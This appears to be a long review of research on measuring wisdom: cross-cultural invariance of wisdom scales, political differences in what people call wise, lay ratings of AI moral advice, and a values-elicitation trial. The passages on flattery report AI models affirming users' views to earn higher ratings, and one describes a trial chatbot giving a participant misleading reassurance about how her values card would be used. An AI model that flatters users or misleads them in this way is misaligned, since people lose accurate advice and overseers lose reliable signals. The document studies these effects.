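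Glück concludes that the theories have much more in common than the instruments do, and that differences in method play a crucial part. But the ratings may also have correlated highly because raters were impressed by the same articulate or moving stories, whatever criteria they were given. Some of the theories also share components, which raises the correlations. Ratings for Ardelt's model and Glück's own correlated at 0.83, but only at 0.48 after Glück removed reflectivity and empathy from the score for her model.

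Differences in method also cannot explain all the disagreement between measures. The SAWS and the 3D-WS are both questionnaires on which people describe themselves in general, yet they agree no better with each other than either does with the Berlin task. The content of the items must be responsible here. The SAWS has items about painful events and the 3D-WS has items about disliking people, and they rank the same participants quite differently, even though two researchers who read the same interview could agree that the speaker is wise.

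The evidence therefore fits the view that the instruments measure several overlapping ideas of wisdom better than the view that they measure one quality well or several unrelated ones. On any of these readings, the instruments' scores are not interchangeable, and a developer who trained a model on one instrument could not use another as an independent check.

Scoring the same answers under two different definitions looks more promising. A developer could train on one set of criteria and keep another for testing, and the results for lay raters suggest that the judges applying the second set might not need much training. Glück also reports that her group failed to build a multiple-choice wisdom test, apparently because many more people can pick out the wisest answer than could have thought of it. That undermines a test of people's own wisdom, but it helps anyone who needs people to compare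 answers.

But the 94 transcripts came from different people telling different stories, some much more thoughtful than others. Answers from one chatbot to one question are far more alike, and correlations usually shrink when scores vary less. The developer would have to measure the agreement again on the model's own answers before relying on it.

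## Whether the instruments work the same way in different cultures

Most wisdom instruments come from North America or the German-speaking countries, and a score that measures wisdom in Michigan may partly measure something else in Tokyo or Istanbul.

### How culture gets into a score

Cultural bias can begin with the choice of components. The Adult Self-Transcendence Inventory (ASTI) counts non-attachment as part of wisdom, and one of its items reads "My happiness is not dependent on other people and things". A grandmother who thinks her happiness ought to depend on how her family is doing will disagree and lose points. She understands the item but has a different idea of a good life.

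Translation can change an item that was clear in the original. The ASTI item "Whatever I do to others, I do to myself" has two possible German translations, one about doing good to others and one about harming them. Koller, Levenson and Glück (2017) explain in *What Do You Think You Are Measuring?* that the translators consulted the scale's author and kept both versions.

People in different cultures also use rating scales differently, with some giving the highest rating more freely than others. *Awe and Wise Reasoning* (Cheng, Jia and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey in which participants rated ways of reasoning about a friend's conflict on a five-point scale. The standard deviation of scores was 0.27 for Chinese participants and 0.73 for Americans. The Chinese participants may have avoided the ends of the scale, or they may have agreed with one another more than the Americans did.

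People who score the answers apply their own norms. A participant asked about a quarrel between two brothers might advise them to say nothing for now and let an uncle settle it. *Aging and Wisdom* (Grossmann, Karasawa and colleagues, 2012) cites research in which Chinese and Japanese adults preferred such indirect methods more than Americans did. A rater who believes that brothers should talk things out may see the participant's advice only as avoidance, while another may give credit for seeking a compromise.

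### What a fair comparison requires

Tests of measurement invariance usually treat each answer as the result of a simple equation:

answer = intercept + loading × wisdom + random error

A question's loading is the strength of its link to wisdom, and its intercept is the part of the answer that doesn't depend on wisdom. The three levels of invariance described earlier permit different comparisons.

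| Level | What must be the same in both groups | What researchers can then compare |
|---|---|---|
| Configural | Which items belong to which component | Whether people's answers have the same structure, but no scores |
| Metric | Also the loadings | Relationships, such as how much wisdom rises with age |
| Scalar | Also the intercepts | Average scores |

Suppose two equally wise groups, each with an average of 2 on the hidden scale, answer four items. In group A, every item has an intercept of 2 and a loading of 1, so the average answer to each is 2 + (1 × 2) = 4. Group B is the same except on an item about looking at a conflict as an observer would. Many people in group B take this to mean standing by while relatives fight, so the item's intercept is only 0.8 and its average answer is 2.8. This one item makes group B look less wise, with an overall average of (4 + 4 + 4 + 2.8) / 4 = 3.7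 compared with group A's 4.0.

A difference in loadings is a more serious problem. If answers to the fourth item were unrelated to wisdom in group B, a one-point rise in everyone's wisdom would raise group A's score by 1 point and group B's by only 0.75. Researchers then couldn't compare even the effects of age or training between the groups.

If only a few intercepts differ, researchers can let those vary between the groups and estimate the averages from the rest. This is called partial scalar invariance. It doesn't make the raw averages comparable, and it relies on the remaining items working the same way in each group.

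### Tests of the questionnaires

Cheng and colleagues gave the Situated Wise Reasoning Scale to 230 people in China and 239 in the United States, and later to another 189 in each country. In both studies, the structure and loadings were similar enough across the two countries, but some intercepts were not. In the first study, the intercepts differed for considering other perspectives and viewing the conflict from outside. In the second, they differed for intellectual humility and the outside view. The scale therefore reached partial scalar invariance.

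The Chinese participants scored about 0.28 points higher than the Americans in the first study. If the scale's five components count equally, a shift of 0.7 points on each of the two affected components would produce the whole gap. Cheng and colleagues therefore advise caution about it. The Americans were also 14 years older on average and came from a different recruitment website. Participants rated how useful each way of reasoning would be, whereas people taking the scale normally rate how far they actually used it. The Chinese participants may only have thought more highly of these strategies.

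Comparisons within each country are safer, because any constant shift in how people there answer cancels out. Americans scored 0.16 points higher when thinking about a friend's conflict than about their own, and Chinese participants scored 0.05 points higher. The gap between these two differences was not statistically significant, so the study gives little evidence that culture affects how much more wisely people reason about others' problems than about their own.

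Koller and colleagues examined the ASTI item by item, using data from 1,215 people in Austria and Germany. Nine psychologists first looked for items that might mean different things to different people. They commented, for example, that both German versions of the item about what one does to others might be "too Christian", and that cultures understand self-acceptance differently. The researchers then tested whether items worked differently by gender, age and student status. They did not test for differences by religion or between the two countries, so the study does not show whether the psychologists' suspicions about culture were right.

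The item that failed most clearly was "I have a good sense of humor about myself". Among people with the same level of self-knowledge, the odds of choosing the higher of two neighbouring answers were nearly twice as high for those under 32 as for older people. Students also agreed with the item more readily than others did. If an item can change its meaning between generations who share a language, researchers can't safely assume that it will keep its meaning in translation.

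In *San Diego Bilgelik Ölçeği*, Akfırat and Akkaya (2022) adapted the San Diego Wisdom Scale (SD-WISE) into Turkish, first trying out a translation on 127 people. They could not find an equivalent for the item about returning a stranger's twenty dollars, so they replaced it with "People think I am selfish", which the scale's developers had considered and rejected. The six components of the original then fitted the answers of 221 people aged 16 to 56. Three items correlated only weakly with the rest of their components (0.15 to 0.19), but the researchers kept them because they considered the content important.

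This result shows that the six components can describe Turkish answers, but it does not establish even metric invariance, because the researchers did not fit the model to Turks and Americans together. The weak spots may not be cultural. The pro-social component had an alpha of 0.47 in Turkey, but *A Self-Compassion and Mindfulness-Based Cognitive Mobile Intervention (Serene)* found an alpha of 0.45 without the Turkish changes. Other researchers have adapted the scale into Hindi, and *Psychometric Properties of the Persian Version Abbreviated Wisdom Scale in Iranian Adults* tested the seven-item version on 500 people in Arak, Iran. A sample from one city cannot show whether its scores are comparable with American ones.

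Studies that use a translated scale often report only its alpha, which is easy to misread because it depends partly on the number of items. The 12-item version of the Three-Dimensional Wisdom Scale (3D-WS) had an alpha of just 0.64 in *Psychological resources and flexibility predict resilient mental health trajectories*, a study of the French covid-19 lockdown, while the full 39-item version reached 0.86 in Carinthia, Austria. But 39 items as closely related as the French twelve would reach 0.85, so the French answers were about as consistent as the Austrian ones. A Chinese version of the full scale reached 0.94 in *The Role of Wisdom in the Cross-Cultural Adaptation of Chinese Visiting Scholars*, a study of academics in Canada. Even with an alpha that high, people can understand the items differently from Ardelt. García-Campayo, del Hoyo and colleagues (2018) went further in *Exploring the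 Wisdom Structure*, using factor analysis to examine a short Spanish version.

Studies often fail to find the five components of the Self-Assessed Wisdom Scale (SAWS). Fung and colleagues could not reproduce them among 157 older people in Hong Kong. They also report that a Portuguese team found a noticeably different set of components, and that an Argentinian team got only a marginal fit after combining the SAWS with another scale. Without a common structure, the scale fails the first level of invariance.

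The poor fit may not be due to culture, however. Leeman also found, in a thesis with 709 respondents, that the original structure did not fit, even though the scale was in its original language. Leeman's 12-item replacement, which has no humour component, worked the same way across age groups and for men and women.

Fung and colleagues' nine-item version fits a single factor well, but they tested it on the same Hong Kong residents whose answers they had used to choose the items. The residents filled it in again after one, two and eight months, so the combined analysis of 369 questionnaires counts many of them two or three times. When researchers later adapted the nine items for Indonesia, they dropped three that contributed little.

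### Japanese and American adults

Performance measures avoid some of these problems, because participants answer in their own words. Grossmann and colleagues interviewed random samples of 186 people in the Tokyo area and 225 in Washtenaw County, Michigan, aged 25 to 75. A little over half of those eligible agreed to take part. Participants read three newspaper articles about conflicts between groups in unfamiliar places. In one, the inhabitants of a poor Pacific island disagreed about whether to let foreign companies drill for oil. In a second session, participants read letters to an advice columnist about conflicts between siblings, friends or spouses. After each text, they said what they thought would happen next and why.

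Trained coders scored the transcripts from 1 to 3 on six criteria, which largely overlapped with those Brienza and colleagues later used for answers about Crimea. The six included considering other perspectives, searching for a compromise, and predicting that the conflict would be resolved.

Longer answers tended to get higher scores, so the researchers removed the effect of length statistically. A person's scores for different stories correlated at only about 0.15 to 0.18, which is far too low to rank individuals by their score on one story but matters less for group averages.

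Among the Americans, wise reasoning rose with age, with a correlation of 0.53 for conflicts between groups and 0.24 for personal conflicts. Among the Japanese, the correlations were −0.01 and −0.06. Young and middle-aged Japanese did better than Americans of the same age on both kinds of conflict. Older Japanese also did better than older Americans on personal conflicts, though by a smaller margin, while older Americans did better on conflicts between groups. Controlling for education, occupation and knowledge-based intelligence made little difference to the age pattern.

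Grossmann and colleagues suggest that Japanese people learn early how to keep the peace, whereas Americans get into more conflicts and go on learning from them. The study's results fit this explanation but did not test it. The study compared people of different ages at one time, so the older Americans may have reasoned more wisely than today's younger Americans even when they were thirty. A later review, also called *Aging and wisdom*, cites two studies that found no age difference in wise reasoning among Americans.

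The criteria may also have favoured one country or the other. Americans of all ages predicted a resolution to personal conflicts more often than the Japanese, by about 0.6 standard deviations, although the Japanese had higher total scores. Grossmann and colleagues suspect that an explicit focus on resolving conflict is not a universal feature of wisdom. Without that criterion, the Japanese lead would have been larger. On the other hand, someone brought up to preserve harmony may mention compromise out of politeness, and the coders would have given that the same credit as a carefully considered compromise.

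Conflicts between groups raise a similar difficulty. The researchers speculate that Japanese people may expect a higher institution to settle them. A participant's prediction that the government will step in and decide is sensible, but it doesn't describe a compromise between the islanders.

To check the scoring, a coder from each country also scored 50 translated answers from the other country, and the coders agreed 80 per cent of the time. This suggests that they applied the criteria similarly, but chance could account for much of the agreement. On a three-point scale, two coders who each assigned scores at random, giving 80 per cent of answers a 1 and splitting the rest evenly between 2 and 3, would agree 66 per cent of the time. Even perfect agreement would not show that mentioning a resolution is an equally good sign of wisdom in both countries.

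### Shared components or the researchers' own values

The main components of wisdom are plausibly shared across many cultures. Glück and Weststrate find that the psychological definitions clearly overlap, and the ASTI builds on the philosopher Trevor Curnow's comparison of ideas about wisdom in different cultures. The factor loadings of the Situated Wise Reasoning Scale were similar in China and the United States. *Dimensions of wisdom perception across twelve countries on five continents* also found mostly similar loadings, but its participants judged how wise other people are instead of describing themselves.

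But a translated questionnaire covers only the components of wisdom that its original developers thought of. If people in Turkey or China consider something else essential to wisdom, testing the translated items won't reveal it. Some researchers in Indonesia have therefore started from the ideas of the Islamic philosopher al-Ghazali instead of translating a Western scale.

Value relativism in the Berlin Wisdom Paradigm and tolerance for divergent values in the SD-WISE are the components most easily suspected of reflecting the researchers' own culture. Asked about the 15-year-old girl who wants to leave home, a participant might say, "I know that some families would let her go, and they have their reasons, but a daughter of that age belongs with her parents." The speaker recognizes that people have different values but does not treat them as equally acceptable. A Berlin rater looking for both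 awareness and acceptance could reasonably give the answer a lower score.

Awareness is easier than acceptance to defend as part of wisdom in any culture, since it is hard to advise a family without knowing what it cares about. Acceptance is a moral position, and it is less clear that every wise person must hold it. In Turkey, the tolerance component had an alpha of 0.53, compared with 0.66 in the Serene study, and one of its items correlated at only 0.15 with the other three. These results are weak evidence that tolerance is a less unified idea there, because Akfırat and Akkaya had a small, mostly young sample and the cause could be a clumsy translation.

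Scores may not be comparable across cultures even for widely accepted components of wisdom. The intercepts that differed between China and the United States were for perspective-taking, intellectual humility and an outside view, which are among the least controversial parts of wisdom. Researchers can drop the items that aren't comparable, as *Strong-ties and weak-ties rationalities* did with several scales in a study of four societies. But a wisdom scale without perspective-taking or humility would leave out much of what it is meant to measure.

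A developer who uses such criteria to score a model's answers has one advantage over the psychologists, because raters in different countries can judge the same answers. If the raters disagree, the developer knows that the norms or the wording differ, and can score awareness of other values separately from acceptance of them. Someone still has to decide which norms the model should follow when it replies to the girl's parents.

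### Where nobody has tested them

When the SD-WISE was new, Jeste said that it needed testing in other cultures and countries (UC San Diego, *Researchers Develop New Tool to Assess Individual's Level of Wisdom*). Studies of its translations have since mostly covered one country at a time. By contrast, Swami, Stieger and colleagues tested whether a life-satisfaction scale works the same way across 65 nations and 40 languages (*Life satisfaction around the world*).

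Full scalar invariance is possible across very different countries. *The Water Insecurity Experiences (WISE) Scales are suitable for use* supports it for a scale given to 4,928 people in the United States, Australia, Bangladesh, Brazil and Uganda. But questions about difficulty getting water are much easier to translate than questions about a sense of oneness with nature.

None of the tests of wisdom instruments described above includes a sample from sub-Saharan Africa, the Arab world, Russia or Central Asia, and the only Latin American study is the Argentinian one. The samples are also narrow within countries. The Japanese sample came from Tokyo and its surroundings, the American sample came from one county in Michigan, and many of the other participants were students or people who take surveys online. Farmers in China or Turkey might understand the items differently from the city dwellers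 who have answered them so far.

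## What people in different countries and political camps call wise

When developers ask a crowd which answers or values are wiser, people judge by their own ideas of wisdom. To find out how widely people share these ideas, psychologists have asked them to describe wise individuals.

### Who seems wise in different countries

*Dimensions of wisdom perception across twelve countries on five continents* (Rudnev and colleagues, 2024) surveyed about 2,700 people. The 16 samples included university students in Canada, the United States, Ecuador and Peru, Meitei speakers in India, Zulu speakers in South Africa and Arabic speakers in Morocco. The study covered parts of the world that tests of the wisdom scales have mostly missed.

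Participants considered ten people: themselves, a scientist, a doctor, a schoolteacher, a politician, a religious person, a fair person, and people aged 12, 45 and 75. Most of these are familiar examples of wisdom, and the researchers added the 12-year-old and the 45-year-old for contrast. Each participant compared one of the ten with each of the others. For each pair, they imagined both people facing a difficult choice with no clear right answer, and said which was more likely to do each of 19 things, such as think logically or care for others' feelings. Afterwards they rated how wise each person was. Comparisons reduce the effect of cultural habits in how people use rating scales, since someone who likes giving high marks can't favour both people.

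Rudnev and colleagues dropped three of the 19 characteristics and used factor analysis to group the other 16 into two dimensions. The first, reflective orientation, covers thinking before acting, thinking logically, controlling emotions and applying past experience. The second, socio-emotional awareness, covers caring about feelings, considering other perspectives and recognising that one might be wrong.

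The researchers grouped the samples into eight cultural regions, and both dimensions appeared in all of them. The loadings were similar across regions except for three characteristics, one of which was considering someone else's perspective. It loaded on socio-emotional awareness in China and on reflective orientation in India. In many wisdom tasks, raters give marks for perspective-taking, so raters in the two countries might give the same marks for different reasons.

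People in different regions also largely agreed about who has these qualities. Where they placed the ten people correlated between regions at an average of 0.97 for reflective orientation and 0.81 for socio-emotional awareness. They saw the doctor and the scientist as the most reflective, and the teacher and the fair person as the most attuned to others.

Reflective orientation correlated more strongly with ratings of wisdom (0.47) than socio-emotional awareness did (0.23). When two people seemed equally reflective, participants on average rated the more caring one as slightly less wise. For example, they rated the scientist wiser than the teacher. Caring raised the ratings only of people who already seemed highly reflective. However, the two dimensions correlated at 0.69, probably because anyone who made a good overall impression got credit for both. Estimating the negative effect of caring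 requires separating these overlapping ratings, so that result deserves less confidence than the others.

Participants rated themselves as less reflective than six of the other nine people, but more socio-emotionally aware than six of them. They may have flattered themselves more about caring because caring is harder to check than logical thinking. If so, people will give more flattering answers on a self-report scale with many items on compassion than on one about careful thought.

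The evidence for agreement between countries is limited. The researchers supplied all 19 characteristics, most of them from existing models of wisdom, so participants could not add anything the models had left out. The samples were also not representative of their countries.

### Whether people see their own values in the wise

The twelve-country study did not compare political camps. Judith Glück and her colleagues began studying political differences in views of wisdom after they asked the public in Carinthia to nominate wise people in 2008 and callers suggested associates of Jörg Haider, the province's right-wing governor, who had just died. In an article for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, Glück recalls that the researchers had never considered these people wise and wondered whether they themselves were projecting their worldviews onto wisdom.

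*Wisdom and value orientations* reports the four studies that followed. In the first, 160 people, mostly students at Austrian universities, filled in a questionnaire about 19 values twice, once for themselves and once as if they were the wisest person they could think of. Politically, 85 placed themselves on the left, 52 in the centre and only 23 on the right. All three camps thought the wise person cared a great deal about benevolence (the welfare of people close to them) and self-direction (freedom to think and act for oneself).

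Participants differed over universal concern, a commitment to equality, justice and protection for everyone. The further right they placed themselves, the less they valued it (a correlation of −0.64) and the less they attributed it to the wise person (−0.38). They therefore projected their own values onto the wise person only in part. The second correlation would have been about as strong as the first if they had simply copied their own values, and near zero if they had all shared one picture of wisdom.

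The averages suggest more projection than the correlations do. The researchers adjusted the scores so that zero was each person's average across all values. On universal concern, the left scored 0.94 and the right −0.49, a gap of about 1.4. They gave their wise people 1.14 and 0.00, a gap only about a fifth smaller. Both camps imagined a wise person more concerned about humanity and more traditional than themselves. With only 23 people on the right, though, none of the differences between their own values and the wise person's was statistically significant.

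In the second study, Glück, Gussnig and Schrottenbacher asked 187 people to imagine an ideally wise person, and split the participants at the median on each value. The half who cared less about benevolence scored 0.17 on it themselves but gave the wise person 1.04. The half who cared more scored 1.22 and gave the wise person 1.48. The two groups agreed much more about the wise person than about their own priorities. The sorting partly explains this, because splitting people by one score guarantees a large gap on that score and usually a smaller one on any other. But it doesn't explain why the lower half expected a wise person to care so much more about benevolence than they did.

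The fourth study fits better with the idea that people project their own values onto the wise person. It had 356 participants, 42 of them on the right. Right-wing orientation correlated at −0.37 with participants' own universalism, a broader value that includes tolerance and care for nature, and at −0.36 with the universalism they attributed to the wise person. The gap between the left and right averages was larger for the wise person (0.79) than for participants' own values (0.57).

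Yet all three camps gave the wise person the same top three values, benevolence, universalism and self-direction, even though right-wing participants put security first for themselves. Left and right cared about equally little for personal achievement themselves, but the right imagined a wise person who cared considerably more about it than the wise person the left imagined. Glück writes that ideas about wise people's values were "much more similar to each other" than people's own values. The second study supports her claim better than the fourth.

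The researchers also tested which values correlate with measured wisdom. In the third study, three of six wisdom measures had no significant correlation with any value. In the fourth, which used 21 items from the SAWS, the 3D-WS and the ASTI, scores correlated at 0.33 with universalism, 0.32 with self-direction, 0.23 with benevolence and −0.33 with conformity. Even the strongest of these correlations accounts for only about 11 per cent of the variation in scores. Scores were unrelated to traditionalism, although participants had imagined wise people as more traditional than themselves. The researchers leave open whether the public is mistaken or the scales weight openness to change too heavily.

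In this sample, universalism was also more common on the left, and conformity and security were more common on the right. A scale with these correlations could easily give left-wing people higher scores whether or not they are wiser.

### Agreeing on traits and disagreeing on cases

Suppose a woman asks a chatbot whether to lend her savings to a cousin whose shop is failing or give them to an earthquake appeal abroad. People from every camp in the Austrian studies would probably agree that a wise adviser cares about both the cousin and the victims, but they can still disagree about which should come first. In the fourth study, right-wing participants thought the wise person cared more about benevolence, or concern for people close to them, than about universalism, or concern for everyone (0.71 against 0.48). Left-wing participants rated the two almost equally. These general priorities don't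 settle what the woman should do with her savings.

*Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment* describes MedEthEx, an early attempt to automate medical ethics that ran into the same difficulty. The program learned from an ethicist's judgments about cases such as a patient refusing treatment. The ethicist rated how strongly each possible response bore on four duties: respecting autonomy, avoiding harm, doing good and being just. She then marked the response she thought right overall. The program looked for a rule that would reproduce all her verdicts, so it could not learn from two trainers who gave different verdicts on the same case. Medical ethicists disagree about cases even when they recognise the same duties.

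A developer can therefore find broad support for a list of wise traits and still have no agreed way to choose between two answers. Rudnev and colleagues told participants only that each person faced a hard choice, not what anyone decided. Agreement about specific contexts, such as that between Republicans and Democrats in Klingefjord and colleagues' trial, is more relevant to a developer than agreement on traits, and ratings of actual advice are more specific still.

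### How people rate moral advice from AI

In *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test* (Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues, 2024), 299 American adults rated moral evaluations without knowing who had written them. They rated GPT-4's evaluations higher than those by university undergraduates for virtue, intelligence and trustworthiness. A reply, *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs* (2025), attributes the difference to style.

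Undergraduates are also an undemanding comparison. *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise* (Dillion, Mondal and colleagues, 2025) compared GPT-4o with the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah, who answers readers' dilemmas in the New York Times column "The Ethicist". According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-4o outperforms human experts in moral reasoning, study finds*, 900 people rated advice on 50 dilemmas and considered the model's more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and accurate, but no more nuanced. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus told Scientific American that people should treat such results cautiously because the column's questions are so difficult.

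In *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*, Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2026) tried to remove the effect of style by giving GPT-4 a sample of Appiah's writing to imitate. They used 20 dilemmas published after the model's release, so it could not have learned his answers. In a pilot study, people who did not know the source chose the model's advice over Appiah's 57 per cent of the time, but rated the two about equally useful when they judged each piece separately. Eleven ethics scholars and clergy in the pilot chose the model's advice 55.5 per cent of the time, but they made too few choices to distinguish this result from a tie.

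Swartwood demands success conditions, and a panel of good judges was one possible way to supply them. The experts on the panel did not clearly prefer either source of advice, and nobody knows whether the two were equally good or the panel missed a difference.

In the main experiment, the researchers divided 642 laypeople into three groups. The first group saw no advice and said they would rather hear from an AI than a human expert in 27.4 per cent of the dilemmas. The second group read both answers with their sources labelled and preferred the AI's in 46.8 per cent. The third group read the same answers without labels and preferred the AI's in 53.7 per cent, so the labels lowered preference for the AI's advice by about seven percentage points. The difference between the first group and the other two is larger but harder to interpret, because the first group chose an adviser while the others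 chose the more useful answer.

In four dilemmas, including one about moving unattended beach gear, people who had read the advice chose the AI less often than people who had not. Appiah gave clear instructions in these cases, while the model's advice was more abstract. Readers may therefore dislike the kind of caution that scores well on wisdom tasks, at least when the problem is simple.

*A moral Turing test* (Garcia, Qian and Palminteri, 2026) found a similar effect of authorship using the much older GPT-3.5. Participants agreed less with judgments they believed came from a machine, regardless of who wrote them. Length, typos and first-person pronouns affected people's guesses about the author but had no direct association with agreement. Some participants may also have disliked a judgment first and then decided that a machine wrote it.

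### Conclusions people like, and flattery

Raters also respond to what the advice recommends. In *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, Landes, Francis and Everett (2026) gave 189 people in the UK advice on everyday dilemmas. In one, someone has promised to sell an uncle a laptop for $200, then finds it would sell for $300 online. GPT-4o wrote four sentences of advice for each side. On a 100-point scale, people rated the advice at 78.9 when it favoured the altruistic choice and 39.2 when it favoured the selfish one. Telling them that a philosopher or ChatGPT had written it made no difference to these ratings.

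The preference is defensible, since keeping a promise to an uncle is probably wiser than breaking it for $100. But raters would presumably also favour their own conclusions on questions that divide political camps, such as whether the cousin or the earthquake victims should come first.

Advice sometimes swayed people even when they rated it poorly. Those who read the selfish advice gave more selfish answers than those who read the altruistic advice. In a later experiment, a recommendation with good reasons persuaded people no more than one with no reasons, though absurd reasons may have put them off. *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (2025) reports a similar result for a dilemma about sacrificing one life to save five. A reader can therefore accept advice without weighing the argument that makes it wise or foolish.

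Conversation gives an adviser more chances to please. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026), participants decided how to split a possible £97 lottery prize between themselves and a malaria charity. Some first discussed the decision with ChatGPT-5.5, some discussed it with another participant, and others decided without talking to anyone. Participants rated the AI about 0.9 standard deviations higher than the human advisers for rationality, trustworthiness and quality of advice, so a randomly chosen AI adviser would get a better rating than a randomly chosen human adviser about 74% of the time.

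The AI also wrote about eight times as much, 525 words per conversation against 64.5, and gave more facts and reasons. It affirmed what the user was inclined to do in 87 per cent of conversations, compared with 47 per cent for the human advisers. The experiment can't separate these influences. A difference in the donations suggested is an unlikely explanation, because advisers of both kinds who named an amount suggested almost the same one on average, about £36. The human advisers were ordinary participants with little reason to write at length, so they are a weaker comparison than Appiah.

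The model's suggestions are striking because it gave the whole £97 to charity in all 20 trials when the researchers asked it to decide directly. Maier and colleagues conclude that it adapted to each user's point of view. Considering the user's view is part of giving good advice, but it can also earn good ratings, so the ratings do not distinguish a model that advises well from one that only optimizes for ratings.

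Other experiments varied flattery directly. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), participants rated sycophantic answers 9 per cent higher in quality than non-sycophantic ones, both for hypothetical situations and in live conversations. They also had more confidence in the flattering model's competence and integrity. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) compared an ordinary chatbot with an objective version and two flattering ones. Users rated the objective version lower on respect, satisfaction and trust, while the ordinary chatbot's ratings did not differ significantly from those of either flattering version.

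People object to flattery when they notice it. *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* (2026) reports that trust and perceived competence rose as answers went from critical to neutral or affirming, then fell when the answers became openly sycophantic. Some participants in *Be Friendly, Not Friends* (2025) dismissed an agreeable chatbot as a "yes man", while others took its agreement as evidence that their argument was strong. Training on ratings like these would probably discourage gushing praise but leave a steady, polite bias towards the user's side, which is harder to spot.

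### What the ratings can tell a developer

Ratings separate competent advice from nonsense well. In another experiment by Landes and colleagues, one version of a chatbot gave deliberately useless advice, such as suggesting interpretive dance to someone whose teammates were not doing their share. People rated its advice −33 on a scale from −50 to 50, compared with 38 for a version meant to help. Developers can use such ratings to remove bad answers and to learn whether people find the rest clear, useful and acceptable.

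Choosing the wiser of two competent answers is much harder, and as in the couples-therapy comparison, nobody checked whether the preferred advice led to better decisions. People rated human and AI advisers very differently, but the amounts they donated from the lottery money did not differ by a statistically significant margin. Average donations were £25.80 after talking to the AI, £28.30 after talking to a person and £30.40 with no advice.

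Developers can still make ratings more informative. They can hide who wrote each answer, compare answers of similar length, and ask people with no stake in the problem as well as the user whose plan it is. For the cousin and the earthquake appeal, they could collect separate ratings from people on the left and the right. If both groups prefer the same answer, shared politics is unlikely to be the reason, although both might still be responding to its confident tone.

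## A trial that asked 500 Americans which values are wiser

A developer can ask a crowd what a good answer would take into account, instead of having it rate finished answers. Klingefjord and colleagues tried this in 2023 with 500 Americans, recruited online to match the population by age, sex and political affiliation. Their method, Moral Graph Elicitation, turns conversations into short descriptions of values, and people then judge which values are wiser. OpenAI paid for the trial. According to OpenAI's *Democratic inputs to AI grant program* (2024), the company received nearly 1,000 applications for ways to involve the public in deciding how AI should behave, and funded ten.

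Each participant chose one of three questions that a user might ask ChatGPT. In the first, a Christian girl who is considering an abortion asks what she should do. In the second, a parent asks how to make a ten-year-old behave who refuses to do his homework and spends all his time at the computer. In the third, a user asks what weapons the rioters used at the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. The researchers picked divisive questions to see whether people who disagree about an answer can agree on what to consider when answering.

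### Where the definition of "wiser" comes from

Klingefjord and colleagues consider one value wiser than another if it makes the other unnecessary in a given context. They take this idea from the philosophers Charles Taylor and Ruth Chang, who describe different ways this can happen.

Taylor calls it an "epistemic gain" when a new outlook corrects an error or omission in the old one. A father who insists on discipline may realize that he cared about it because he wanted his son to feel proud of finishing something. He can then attend to the pride directly, and notice when more discipline gets in its way. Chang writes about conflicting values. A nurse torn between honesty and tact might find that what she cares about is whether the patient can take in the news and act on it. She can use that concern to decide when to be blunt and when to wait, so in Chang's terms it is a more comprehensive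 value than either honesty or tact.

A shift in focus does not count as a gain in wisdom. A parent who stops trying to spark a child's curiosity and focuses on a healthy family life has decided that something else is important. Family life doesn't serve the purpose that curiosity did, so neither value is wiser than the other.

The definition lets people judge one step at a time without agreeing on a general theory of right and wrong. But people can wrongly believe they have learned something. A man who concludes that his concern for fairness was only a wish to win may think he understands himself better, when he has just become more cynical. Votes are therefore evidence of real gains only if the voters can tell real gains from apparent ones.

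### From a slogan to a values card

Each participant first talks to a chatbot based on GPT-4, which asks what ChatGPT should consider in its reply. People often respond with a rule or a slogan. The chatbot then asks what good the rule protects, when they last made such a choice, or whom they admire for choosing well. It also asks what they or that person paid attention to. It puts these criteria on a values card, leaving out any that are only means to an end, and participants can ask it to change the card. In the trial, 97 per cent of participants ended up with a card.

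Each card has a title, a summary and a list of things to attend to, and the list matters most. "Honesty", for example, becomes several cards. One person attends to the limits of the evidence for a claim, another to how a listener might misunderstand the words, and a third to a bodily sense of whether they mean what they are saying. A rater could check a chatbot's reply against any one of these lists much more easily than against the word "honesty".

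Klingefjord and colleagues print one whole conversation. The participant first wrote that abortion is murder and that the baby feels pain and has a soul. She then recalled that when she thought she was pregnant in college, she would have had an abortion, and said that her faith had matured since. The chatbot gave her a card called "Religious Adherence", under which ChatGPT would help users keep to their religious beliefs. She approved, but only for Christian users, because encouraging a Muslim or a Buddhist in their faith would violate her own. The chatbot replied that the card would not guide conversations with all users. She objected again and finally accepted the card "only with fellow Christians".

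The chatbot's reassurance was misleading, because the researchers were collecting values for a single model that would serve everyone. The card printed with the conversation leaves out both her restriction and her first concern, the unborn child.

The researchers count this conversation as a success because the card is much less ideological than her opening message. They think many conflicts over values are illusory, since people often use slogans to defend something the other side also cares about. This is plausible for some slogans, but a card can also leave out a real disagreement. Someone who believes that abortion kills a child and someone who does not could both accept a card about living by one's faith, and still want ChatGPT to tell the girl opposite things.

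Before the trial, Edelman and Klingefjord warned in the Meaning Alignment Institute's *Introducing Democratic Fine-Tuning*, under the heading "Leading the Witness", that the chatbot could give people cards that misrepresent their position, and might even plant values that serve whoever runs the system. In the trial, most participants said that the values they submitted and voted for expressed what they cared about, and people whose first message was ideological were about as likely to say so as the rest. Few people therefore felt misrepresented, but their answers can't rule out planted values, because a person whom a chatbot has talked into a value will also say that the value is theirs.

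The system compares each new card with the existing ones to stop near-identical cards from splitting the vote. GPT-4 judges whether two cards match, partly by whether people following them would pay attention to exactly the same things. If they match, the participant sees the existing card instead and says how well it fits. When the researchers later asked participants about these merged cards, 95 per cent felt well represented. The process left 85 distinct values.

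### Stories about people who change their values

GPT-4 then looks for pairs of cards where one might be a wiser version of the other. For each pair, it identifies the deeper aim the two values share, what the change from old to new clarified about the old value, and how each item on the old card looks from the new point of view. It combines these into a short first-person story about someone who makes that change.

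For the parenting question, it paired "Inspiring Discipline" with "Igniting Curiosity" for when someone lacks motivation. The story's narrator used to stick to routines and often felt exhausted. Then a chat with a friend about astronomy excited the narrator and led to hours of eager reading. The narrator concludes that curiosity leads to more enjoyable and lasting personal growth.

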